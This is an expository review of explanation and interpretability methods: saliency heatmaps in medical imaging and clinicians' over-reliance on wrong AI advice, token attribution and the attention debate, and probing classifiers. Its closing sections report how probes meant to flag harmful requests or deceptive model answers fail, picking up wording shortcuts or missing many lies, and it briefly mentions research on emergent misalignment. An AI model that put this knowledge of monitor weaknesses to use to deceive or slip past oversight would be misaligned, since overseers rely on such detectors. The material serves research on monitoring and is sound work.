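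The radiologists overruled fewer wrong predictions when they had heatmaps, but this difference is based on only about five X-rays per person and could be due to chance. The decrease in the experiment with words was not statistically significant either. Still, neither result is evidence that the explanations helped people recognise bad advice.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites the radiologists' improvement as evidence that heatmaps help users tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. It quotes a general statement by Senoner and colleagues that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. That was true of the factory workers, but the radiologists' figures suggest the opposite.

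Heatmaps did worse in a study with a much less accurate model. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed X-rays of arms and hands to 94 radiographers (the staff who take X-rays) and student radiographers. The model was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Participants answered first on their own, again after seeing a Grad-CAM heatmap, and again after reading the model's answer and its confidence.

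When the model was right, the heatmap left participants' accuracy at 49.2%, and the verdict then raised it to 62.6%. When the model was wrong, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 58.8% after the heatmap and to 57.5% after the verdict. The clearest harm was on examinations that showed an abnormality, where the heatmap was followed by a statistically significant drop in accuracy from 65.9% to 57.6%. The verdict then raised it to 72.4%. Rainey and colleagues collected these answers online in 2021, and about 43% of participants used a phone, which is poorly suited to finding fractures. No group looked at the images twice without AI help, so some of the changes may have nothing to do with the heatmap.

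Wrong advice can do harm even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. When later suggestions were wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

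Experience protected readers better against false AI findings in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers searched brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). When the AI gave false findings, the share of readings rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. Each group had only 30 readings, too few to establish that false findings don't sway experts, and the mammogram results suggest that they do.

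Making explanations more accurate may not solve the problem. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared textual and visual explanations and found that they helped when the explanation and the AI's advice were both right or both wrong. When the advice was wrong, a correct explanation misled people into agreeing with it, as might happen when a heatmap marks a real abnormality beside the wrong diagnosis. Clinicians could see this often, because heatmaps for false alarms usually looked plausible in the tests by Chapagai and colleagues.

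### What 51 studies measured

These experiments are a small part of the research on clinicians and explanations. Most of it is about clinicians' opinions of the explanations. Some clinicians like heatmaps a great deal. One radiologist told Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong that the heatmap "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw".

The review by Ud Din and colleagues shows how common this kind of evidence is. The table gives the number of studies that explicitly measured each outcome.

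| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clinical decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Practical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The safety studies tested whether clinicians would accept wrong predictions, and their results are the least favourable. In one, ten clinicians still agreed with the model 86% of the time on cases that had been deliberately misclassified. In another, more detailed explanations lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer. Two studies reported an improvement, but both changed how the AI's advice was presented instead of adding a heatmap to a prediction.

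The 23 positive results for clinical decisions probably overstate what explanations achieve, because a count of positive results can credit the explanation with gains that came from the prediction. One example Ud Din and colleagues give is a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 88.5% with AI and SmoothGrad maps. The prediction alone raised accuracy to 87.7%, so the maps added 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. When the maps led surgeons to change their minds, the change was a mistake 31% of the time.

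The studies also tend to be small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the review rates only eight as having a low risk of bias. It leaves out the Michigan trial and the experiment by Senoner and colleagues, so it overstates the field's lack of randomized controlled trials. It does discuss, outside its main count, an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on incorrect suggestions, even though the researchers had designed the maps by hand.

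A broader review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found similarly mixed results. Of 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm.

Few studies took place in working hospitals. During the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic, Carlile, Hurt and colleagues introduced an algorithm for reading chest X-rays in a San Diego emergency department (*Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, 2020). Ud Din and colleagues report that the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses after seeing its predictions and heatmaps, although the model was accurate.

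This result is a reason not to assume that an effect seen in an online experiment will appear on a busy ward. It is weak evidence about heatmaps in particular, because physicians saw them together with the predictions and apparently acted on neither. The review classes the maps as Grad-CAM, but the algorithm had learned from 22,000 annotations by radiologists and coloured each X-ray by the probability of pneumonia. The colours may therefore have been the model's prediction, not an explanation of it. In another deployment, by contrast, diagnosis of narrowed neck arteries improved at three centres.

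### Similar cases, altered images and medical concepts

Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations that give clinicians something to compare. In one study, the accuracy of 16 clinicians rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they were shown similar past cases, and specialists benefited most. Another study gave ten clinicians arguments for and against a diagnosis. Their accuracy improved, and their trust in the AI better matched its reliability. These are the two studies in the review that reported an improvement in safety.

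The results make sense, because a clinician who has to weigh two possibilities can't just accept one answer. But 26 clinicians are too few to show that the approach works, especially since the first gain was only 2.1 points. The studies also changed other things besides the explanation. Arguments on both sides might help by making the AI sound less certain, whether or not they describe anything the model computed.

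Counterfactual explanations show how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer, for instance by clearing a cloudy patch from a lung. The main study randomly assigned 118 participants, the most of any study in the review, to see either counterfactuals or one of two kinds of heatmap, LIME or LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation). Counterfactuals scored clearly higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not medical experts, a limitation noted in the review, which still uses the study as its strongest evidence for example-based explanations. The study can't show whether counterfactuals would help a radiologist reject a wrong diagnosis.

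Concept-based explanations describe a prediction in medical terms, such as whether an ultrasound image shows the right anatomical landmarks. In the largest study, 46 clinicians at six hospitals reviewed these explanations for fetal growth scans and judged them useful in about three-quarters of cases. In a smaller study, five gastroenterologists preferred concept-based explanations to gradient-based heatmaps.

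Three studies of prostate MRI allow a rough comparison. In the first, ten radiologists rated heatmaps and other attribution methods poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. A companion study with ten radiologists found no improvement in detecting lesions. The third gave seven radiologists interactive explanations based on concepts and reported better understanding, trust and lesion scoring. The studies used different designs, so the type of explanation may not account for the whole difference in results.

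Medical vocabulary can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In one of the six safety studies, six clinicians saw scores for medical attributes along with typical example images. Their confidence rose whether the model's prediction was correct or wrong.

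## Scoring the words of a prompt by gradients and attention

Token attribution colours the words of a prompt by how much they supposedly mattered to the output, much like a heatmap. Many of the methods come from image research and still have some of the problems they had there. Different methods often give conflicting scores, and a planted shortcut can show up under one method but not another. Coloured words can also make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is right.

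### How the methods score a token

A token enters the model as a vector, so its gradient is also a vector, which researchers have to reduce to one number. They often use the gradient's length, which measures how sensitive the output is to the token but has no sign. Gradient × input multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the token's vector and adds the products. Integrated gradients works similarly, but averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, as it does for images.

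Deletion needs no gradients. The researcher removes a word, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. Removing a word can make the text ungrammatical, so many researchers replace it with a neutral token instead. LIME makes many copies of the text with random words removed and fits a simple linear model to the results. Attention weights require no extra computation, because the model already uses them to set how much it draws on each token.

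For text, researchers also use baselines other than a vector of zeros, such as the mask token, which hides words during some kinds of training, and the padding token, which fills up short texts. An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a model rates the film review "Moving but slow" by multiplying each word's vector by a learned weight and adding the results. Each vector has only one number, and the mask token's vector is 2.

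| | moving | but | slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Weight (the gradient) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 4 | −2 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 2 | −6 | −3 |

By absolute value, "slow" ranks highest with the gradient, "moving" with integrated gradients from the zero baseline, and "but" with integrated gradients from the mask baseline. The word "slow" counts in favour of the film with one baseline and against it with the other. Both calculations are correct. The review scores 5, three zeros score 0 and three mask tokens score 12, so the attributions should add up to 5 for the zero baseline and −7 for the mask baseline, and they do. Because this model is linear, replacing one word at a time with the mask token would give the same scores as the last row. Deletion scores therefore depend on the replacement, just as integrated gradients scores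 depend on the baseline.

Deletion can also miss words that duplicate each other. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and either is enough for a negative rating, deleting only one leaves the rating unchanged, so both score zero.

When a model generates text, researchers must also decide which output to explain. After "Rome is in", the score for "Italy" partly reflects grammar, since a place name fits there. Ferrando and colleagues describe a contrastive method that would instead explain the difference between the scores for "Italy" and, say, "France". This removes much of what contributes to both scores and leaves what makes one higher than the other.

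### Shortcuts planted in text classifiers

The methods disagree on real models too. In one film review, the gradient's length ranked the word "eastwood" highest of all tokens, gradient × input and LIME ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients ranked it near the middle. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to show why a developer wouldn't know what to conclude.

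To find out which methods were right, they planted shortcuts in three datasets of film reviews and Wikipedia comments by inserting made-up tokens into some texts and setting the labels to match. In the simplest version, a single token indicated the label. In another, two tokens appeared together and their order determined the label. Classifiers trained on this data correctly labeled at least 99.7% of new texts containing the shortcut, while classifiers trained on the original data correctly labeled 50%. The researchers could therefore be confident that the classifiers trained on the altered data relied on the planted tokens.

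They compared BERT, a transformer, with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text in sequence. The table shows each method's precision on short film reviews, meaning the share of its top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut. They counted only the top token for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the ordered pair.

| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair |
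|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, mask token (BERT) or unknown-word token (LSTM) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, padding token | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

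The method that worked best for BERT worked worst for the LSTM on ordered pairs. With integrated gradients on BERT, the padding token was the best baseline for one shortcut and the worst for the other. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient instead of taking its length reduced precision to below 0.5 on every dataset, probably because positive and negative numbers cancelled out.

On BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline did exactly as well as gradient × input, so averaging gradients along the path did not help. This is probably because BERT rescales every token's vector to a standard size before its first layer. Shrinking the vectors towards zero therefore doesn't change what that layer receives until they reach zero, and the path adds no new information.

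These results are more encouraging than those for the tagged hand X-rays, since at least one method found nearly every planted token in each column. But a developer who doesn't know what kind of shortcut to expect can't tell which method to trust. The precision figures also come only from models that had learned the shortcut, so they don't show how often a method would highlight the same tokens in a model that ignored them, as heatmaps did with watermarks.

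Some shortcuts are easy to recognise once highlighted. Earlier research found that film-review classifiers largely ignored the rest of a review if it contained a rating such as "7 / 10". Other shortcuts, such as how many words two sentences share, don't belong to any one token. Colouring words shows these poorly, just as a heatmap is poor at showing that a whole X-ray is blurred.

### A limit on scores that add up

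Integrated gradients is popular partly because its scores add up to the total change in output from the baseline. SHAP, a method from game theory that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, has the same property. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such scores can be useless for predicting how a model responds when an input changes.

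Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. "Complete" means the scores add up in this way. "Linear" means that if a model only sums separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Two models, each with a single input, show the problem. Model A's output equals its input. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily to 1 as the input reaches 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, both outputs have risen by 1, so every complete method gives the input a score of 1 in both models. But a slightly larger input would raise A's output and lower B's. The plain gradient distinguishes them, since it is 1 for A and −2 for B.

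The theorem expresses this as a limit on any test that relies on the feature's score:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the chance that the test detects some behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is the chance that it correctly reports no such behaviour in a model that doesn't. Both are worst cases over all the models under consideration. If a test's sensitivity is 90%, its specificity can be at most 10%, which is no better than guessing.

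The proof requires that the feature can take a range of values around the input, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range the user is asking about. The set of possible models must also include some that behave one way near the input and quite differently further away, as neural networks of moderate size can. Integrated gradients and SHAP give correct answers for linear models, which can't behave this way. The theorem also does not cover every attribution method. It excludes the plain gradient, for example, which is reliable for small enough changes. It is therefore narrower than Sarpong and Commey (2026) suggest in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, where they describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

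A worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method performed close to random guessing on images. The image experiments tested single pixels, which is harder than testing regions, and none of the experiments used text.

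The researchers recommend deciding exactly what to find out, then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. They calculate that checking ten pixels of a watermark this way could take about 20,000 runs, even for a model whose output can't change abruptly. To find out whether a particular word in a prompt matters, someone can replace it with a few alternatives and compare the answers.

### The dispute over attention

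Attention weights need no baseline, and for several years researchers commonly presented them as explanations. The dispute that followed was mainly about LSTM classifiers with a single attention step. Such a model computes an activation hₜ for each word and gives each activation a weight αₜ. The weights add up to 1, and the model bases its prediction on the weighted sum Σₜ αₜhₜ. A word with a weight of 0.6 therefore looks six times as important as one with a weight of 0.1.

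Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention explained a model's predictions, it should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They ranked words by attention and by gradients, and compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for posts about baseball and hockey. In simpler models, where each activation depended on only one word, it was about 0.65 for both.

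Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained models while leaving the activations alone. In one negative film review, the word "waste" seemed largely responsible for the prediction, judging by the original weights. They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the model's output at 0.01. Shuffling that review's weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. For many texts in every dataset, they found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. The clearest exception was hospital notes that the model classified as describing diabetes, where a few words seem to have been decisive.

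The structure of an LSTM helps to explain this, because each word's activation also carries information from the words around it. If every activation in a review would lead to an output of 0.01 on its own, any weighted average of them will too.

This experiment proves that different attention weights can produce the same prediction, so an attention heatmap can't establish that the model made its prediction because of the highlighted words. The experiment doesn't prove that the original weights are misleading. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not the ground truth either, and that the model's attention mechanism might never produce the weights they found.

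In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected mainly that the substitute weights came from a separate search for each text and not from any working model. They also questioned some of the datasets. When they gave every word equal weight, a news classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The model hardly needed attention for this task, so changing the weights there is no evidence against attention as an explanation.

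For four other tasks, they trained a second model to match the first one's predictions while attending to different words. The second model managed this, but its attention weights usually differed less from the original's than those found by the separate searches. On film reviews, the second model had an F1 score of 0.906, about the same as the original's 0.902, and its attention differed from the original's by 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.69. Two trained models can therefore make nearly the same predictions with quite different attention.

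Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the weights to guide a simple network that processes each word separately. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anemia notes | Film reviews, sentences (SST) | Film reviews, full (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
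| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights guided the simple network better than equal weights did on all four tasks, while the alternative weights did worse than equal ones on both sets of film reviews. So attention had learned which words are useful for the task, but this doesn't show which words the LSTM relied on. A radiologist's outline of a tumour would probably help a simple network too, even though the outline contains no information about any other model.

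The two papers are therefore compatible. Wiegreffe and Pinter find the weak correlation between attention and gradients convincing, and they advise caution to anyone who wants attention to provide the one faithful explanation. They reject only the inference that attention weights mean nothing because other weights would have worked. Later work left the matter open. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that very different weights may be another valid explanation. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the second-model method did not produce different attention for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

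Attention is even harder to interpret in today's language models because each layer has many sets of weights. A weight also doesn't reflect the size of the vector it multiplies, so a token with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 1 contributes less than one with a weight of 0.3 and a vector of length 5. Ferrando and colleagues describe newer methods that take the vectors into account and have done well on classification benchmarks.

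*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) illustrates the problem using prompts that tell a model not to say a certain word. In the cases where the model was most inclined to say it, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model broke the rule and 0.012 when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. Someone looking at these weights could not have told whether the model would disobey.

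### Deletion tests on large models

A large language model generates its answer token by token, and each new token has its own set of scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that noise in the gradients can accumulate over these steps. Researchers have adapted the deletion test from medical imaging to check these scores.

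*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaced the sentences of a prompt with end-of-text tokens, in order of the sentences' scores, and measured how quickly the probability of the model's output fell. On two models with about 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, the paper's graph-based method beat the five existing methods it builds on in all 40 comparisons. This is good evidence that its rankings are better by this measure, but the replacement tokens could disrupt the model wherever they appear, as black patches did on breast scans, because a model would rarely see them repeated in the middle of a prompt. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) could have the same problem, since it replaces tokens with zeros, which normally match no token.

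*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if its scores predict what happens when someone changes the input in a way the model has been trained on. By this standard, gradients fail because they can't predict the effect of a change as large as replacing a word, and ordinary deletion fails because the model wasn't trained on text with gaps. Including masked text in training would fix the problem with deletion, but that doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

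Large models can also reconstruct text that a test deletes. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) measured how much a model's output changed when the sentences it supposedly relied on were removed. The effect was limited for every method, because models can write plausible text from memory. A small effect may therefore mean that the sentence was irrelevant, or that the model used it but could manage without it.

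Randomization tests may give different results for these models than for image models, as they did for text classifiers. Gradient × input is especially suspect because, if some tokens have much longer vectors than others, they could get high scores even after a researcher has randomized every layer above those vectors.

### What coloured words do to readers

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment designed so that people could gain little just by following the AI more often. The AI was about as accurate on the chosen questions as people working alone, and participants could not earn a bonus by always following it. The study had 1,626 participants and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test.

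LIME selected the words to highlight in the reviews. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Adding highlights for the predicted answer gave 88%, not a significant difference. On the other tasks, too, adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's answer and confidence.

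The average combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations for the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The radiologists who saw heatmaps showed a similar pattern, though the harm in their case could have been due to chance. On book reviews, highlights raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious, so participants learned to rely on it less.

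Better explanations did not solve the problem. Some participants saw highlighted phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand, but they were not significantly more accurate. The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but disagreeing helps only if the person can find the right answer without the AI, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

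### Highlights as a guide to what to test

Token scores are more useful when someone can check each one immediately. For *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), researchers trained a classifier to detect descriptions of injury in fiction and asked people to find ones it would miss. Participants edited a violent passage until the classifier's score fell below a threshold. A tool used saliency scores to help them choose which tokens to replace and where to insert new ones.

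A misleading score did little harm in this task, because the classifier rescored the edited passage and the participant could try something else. Heatmaps of COVID-19 networks were useful for the same reason. But this kind of search stays close to the starting passage and takes a lot of human effort.

Attribution can also guide changes to training. *TAME* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers starts to behave badly on other subjects. It scores tokens in the training answers rather than in a prompt. The bad answers were about medicine, but in a small Llama model, medical terms received less than a sixth of the high scores expected from their frequency, while words expressing unwarranted certainty received more than twice as many as expected. Masking the top-scoring 40% of tokens made misaligned answers 23 times rarer in the Llama model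 and 36 times rarer in a Qwen model. Masking so much of the training data might weaken any learned behaviour, so these results should be compared with those from masking a random 40%.

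## Reading concepts from a language model's activations with probes

Saliency maps for text highlight the words that may have influenced a model's output. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's activations, are meant to show what the model detected in those words. A successful probe shows that a property can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Some recent probes for deception and harmful requests have also learned shortcuts, much as X-ray networks learned to recognise which hospital an image came from.

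### How a probe is trained

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the tone of a review. The researcher collects reviews labelled positive or negative, runs each one through the model, and saves an activation x from one layer, often at the last token. The model's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe then computes the probability that the review is positive:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

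The product w · x measures how far the activation points in the direction w, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to make the following loss as small as possible on average, where y is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one:

loss = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

With the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, the activations (3, 1) and (−2, 1) scored 2.6 and −0.4. If b is −1, the probabilities are σ(1.6) = 0.83 and σ(−1.4) = 0.20. If the first review is positive and the second negative, the losses are small (0.18 and 0.22). If the second review were also positive, its loss would be 1.62, and training would shift w and b to reduce it. The researcher then tests the trained probe on new reviews. TCAV, which detected the planted hospital tags, combines a probe of this kind with a gradient.

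Probing became one of the main ways to study language models, but Belinkov (2021) warns in *Probing Classifiers* that it has several methodological limitations. One is that a probe can read information that the model doesn't use. Zech and colleagues faced the same limitation when they trained a network to identify the hospital an image came from, since its success didn't show what their pneumonia network relied on.

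Another limitation is that the probe, rather than the language model, may compute the concept. If an activation preserves all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a version of the randomization test to measure this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these tags from text, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag.

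They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A larger probe, with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe gained 0.1 points of accuracy but could memorise almost any set of tags, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points.

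This test gives the random labels only to the probe, unlike the shuffled-label test for heatmaps. It therefore measures how much the probe can memorise, not whether the probe's results depend on the network's training.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but its control tag never changes, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. The test can also contradict other checks. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe's accuracy on random tags was 74.5%, less than 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although an earlier comparison had suggested the opposite. Part of the difficulty is that ELMo and its successors represent the identity of each word, and the random tag depends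 only on that identity, so a high control score doesn't come from the probe alone.

Researchers still use control tasks but adapt them to test for the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among activations at the same position. The real probes beat the control probes by an average of 0.284 AUC on one model and 0.263 on another, so they had learned more than the position.

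### Probes on untrained networks

Probing a network that has never been trained is the counterpart of erasing an image network's weights. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) found that the layers of a digit-reading network made the digits easier to classify even before any training. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two layers with random layers placed on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. The table shows the linear probe's results for parts of speech.

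| Layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe predicts parts of speech only slightly more accurately from ELMo's second layer than from an untrained layer. The untrained layer's random weights scramble the word vectors but leave the words identifiable, and a word is usually a good guide to its part of speech. Memorising each word's random tag is harder from ELMo's second layer, so the probe there must rely more on something ELMo learned from context. The untrained layer did clearly worse on a task that depends more on context, finding the word to which each word is grammatically attached. Accuracy was 79.9% from the untrained layer, compared with 89.7% and 84.5% from ELMo's trained layers.

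More recent results also vary by task. Across 247 grammatical tasks in *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023), probes did significantly worse on randomly initialised models than on trained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three current language models for dimensions that correspond to concepts, without training probes. Average scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained models and from 0.60 to 0.68 for random ones, where 0.5 is chance. The study attributes the random models' scores to similarities between word vectors that survive the random layers.

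In medicine, *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) probed networks trained on recordings of brain waves. In three of six networks, the untrained version classified sleep stages at least as well as the trained one. Untrained versions of the same network with different random weights differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115, so a single untrained network is not a reliable baseline.

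### Removing what the probe found

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by removing that property from the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changed. DeGrave and colleagues used similar logic when they swapped the markers on X-rays.

The method starts with an ordinary linear probe. If its direction u has length 1, the researchers replace each activation x with

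x′ = x − (u · x)u

For the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (3, 1), u · x is 2.6, so x′ is (3, 1) − (1.56, 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08). Its score in that direction is 0.864 − 0.864 = 0, so the old probe gets no information from it. A new probe may still find the property in another direction, so the researchers repeat the process until new probes are barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

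Removing directions from a model's activations damages them, whatever information those directions carry. Elazar and colleagues therefore removed the same number of random directions as a baseline. They tested BERT on predicting words it could see in the text, which it did with about 94% accuracy before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
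|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is strong, because removing information about them did far more damage than removing random directions. Without that information, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final" in some sentences. The result for grammatical relations is less informative, because removing them meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations. That leaves only 30, and removing random directions was nearly as destructive.

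Probes could also read where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not harm the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy is weak evidence of whether the model uses a property. Across the six properties, accuracy and importance were almost uncorrelated, although six is a small number for such a comparison.

The phrase result is also less clear when the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training. Accuracy was 57.7% before anything was removed, 56.2% after removing information about phrase ends, and 57.3% after removing random directions, so BERT may make slight use of phrase ends. The method is also limited because it removes only what a linear probe can find, and it can remove other properties that tend to occur with the intended one.

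### Harmful requests and their wording

A probe can be useful even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. Companies want to know when a user asks for help with an attack, and running a probe takes little extra compute because the model produces the activations anyway. For this purpose, the probe has to respond to the harm itself rather than to something that happened to accompany it in the training data.

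Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were right more than 98% of the time on new prompts from the same collections. When tested on two other collections of harmful prompts, the probes recognised at most 43.4% of the prompts, and in one case none.

Several experiments showed what the probes had learned instead:

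- A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases had an accuracy of 84% to 100% on the original collections, so a probe didn't need to detect harm to do well there.
- The researchers made the prompts harmless but preserved their structure, for example by asking how to make bread instead of a bomb. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these correctly and flagged the rest as harmful.
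- Rewording the harmless prompts raised accuracy to between 82.7% and 100%, so the probes had been reacting largely to the phrasing.
- On safe questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, the false alarm rate was 40% to 80%.

Like the COVID-19 networks, these probes could exploit any difference between the sources of their positive and negative examples, here the style of the prompts. Wang and colleagues got similar results with other classifiers and layers, and they blame the probing method itself. But all the probes learned from collections that differed in style, so the experiments can't distinguish a fault in probing from one in the training data. When asked directly whether prompts were harmful, the models themselves classified at least 96.5% of each collection correctly.

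### Detecting deception

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and other researchers published deception probes that several later studies build on. They trained one probe to distinguish true statements that followed an instruction to be honest from the same statements after an instruction to be dishonest. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false alarm rate of 1%.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated this work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses. Even a 1% false alarm rate can be a problem where deception is rare. If a model gives a million honest responses and 100 deceptive ones, a probe with these rates raises about 10,000 false alarms and 73 correct ones.

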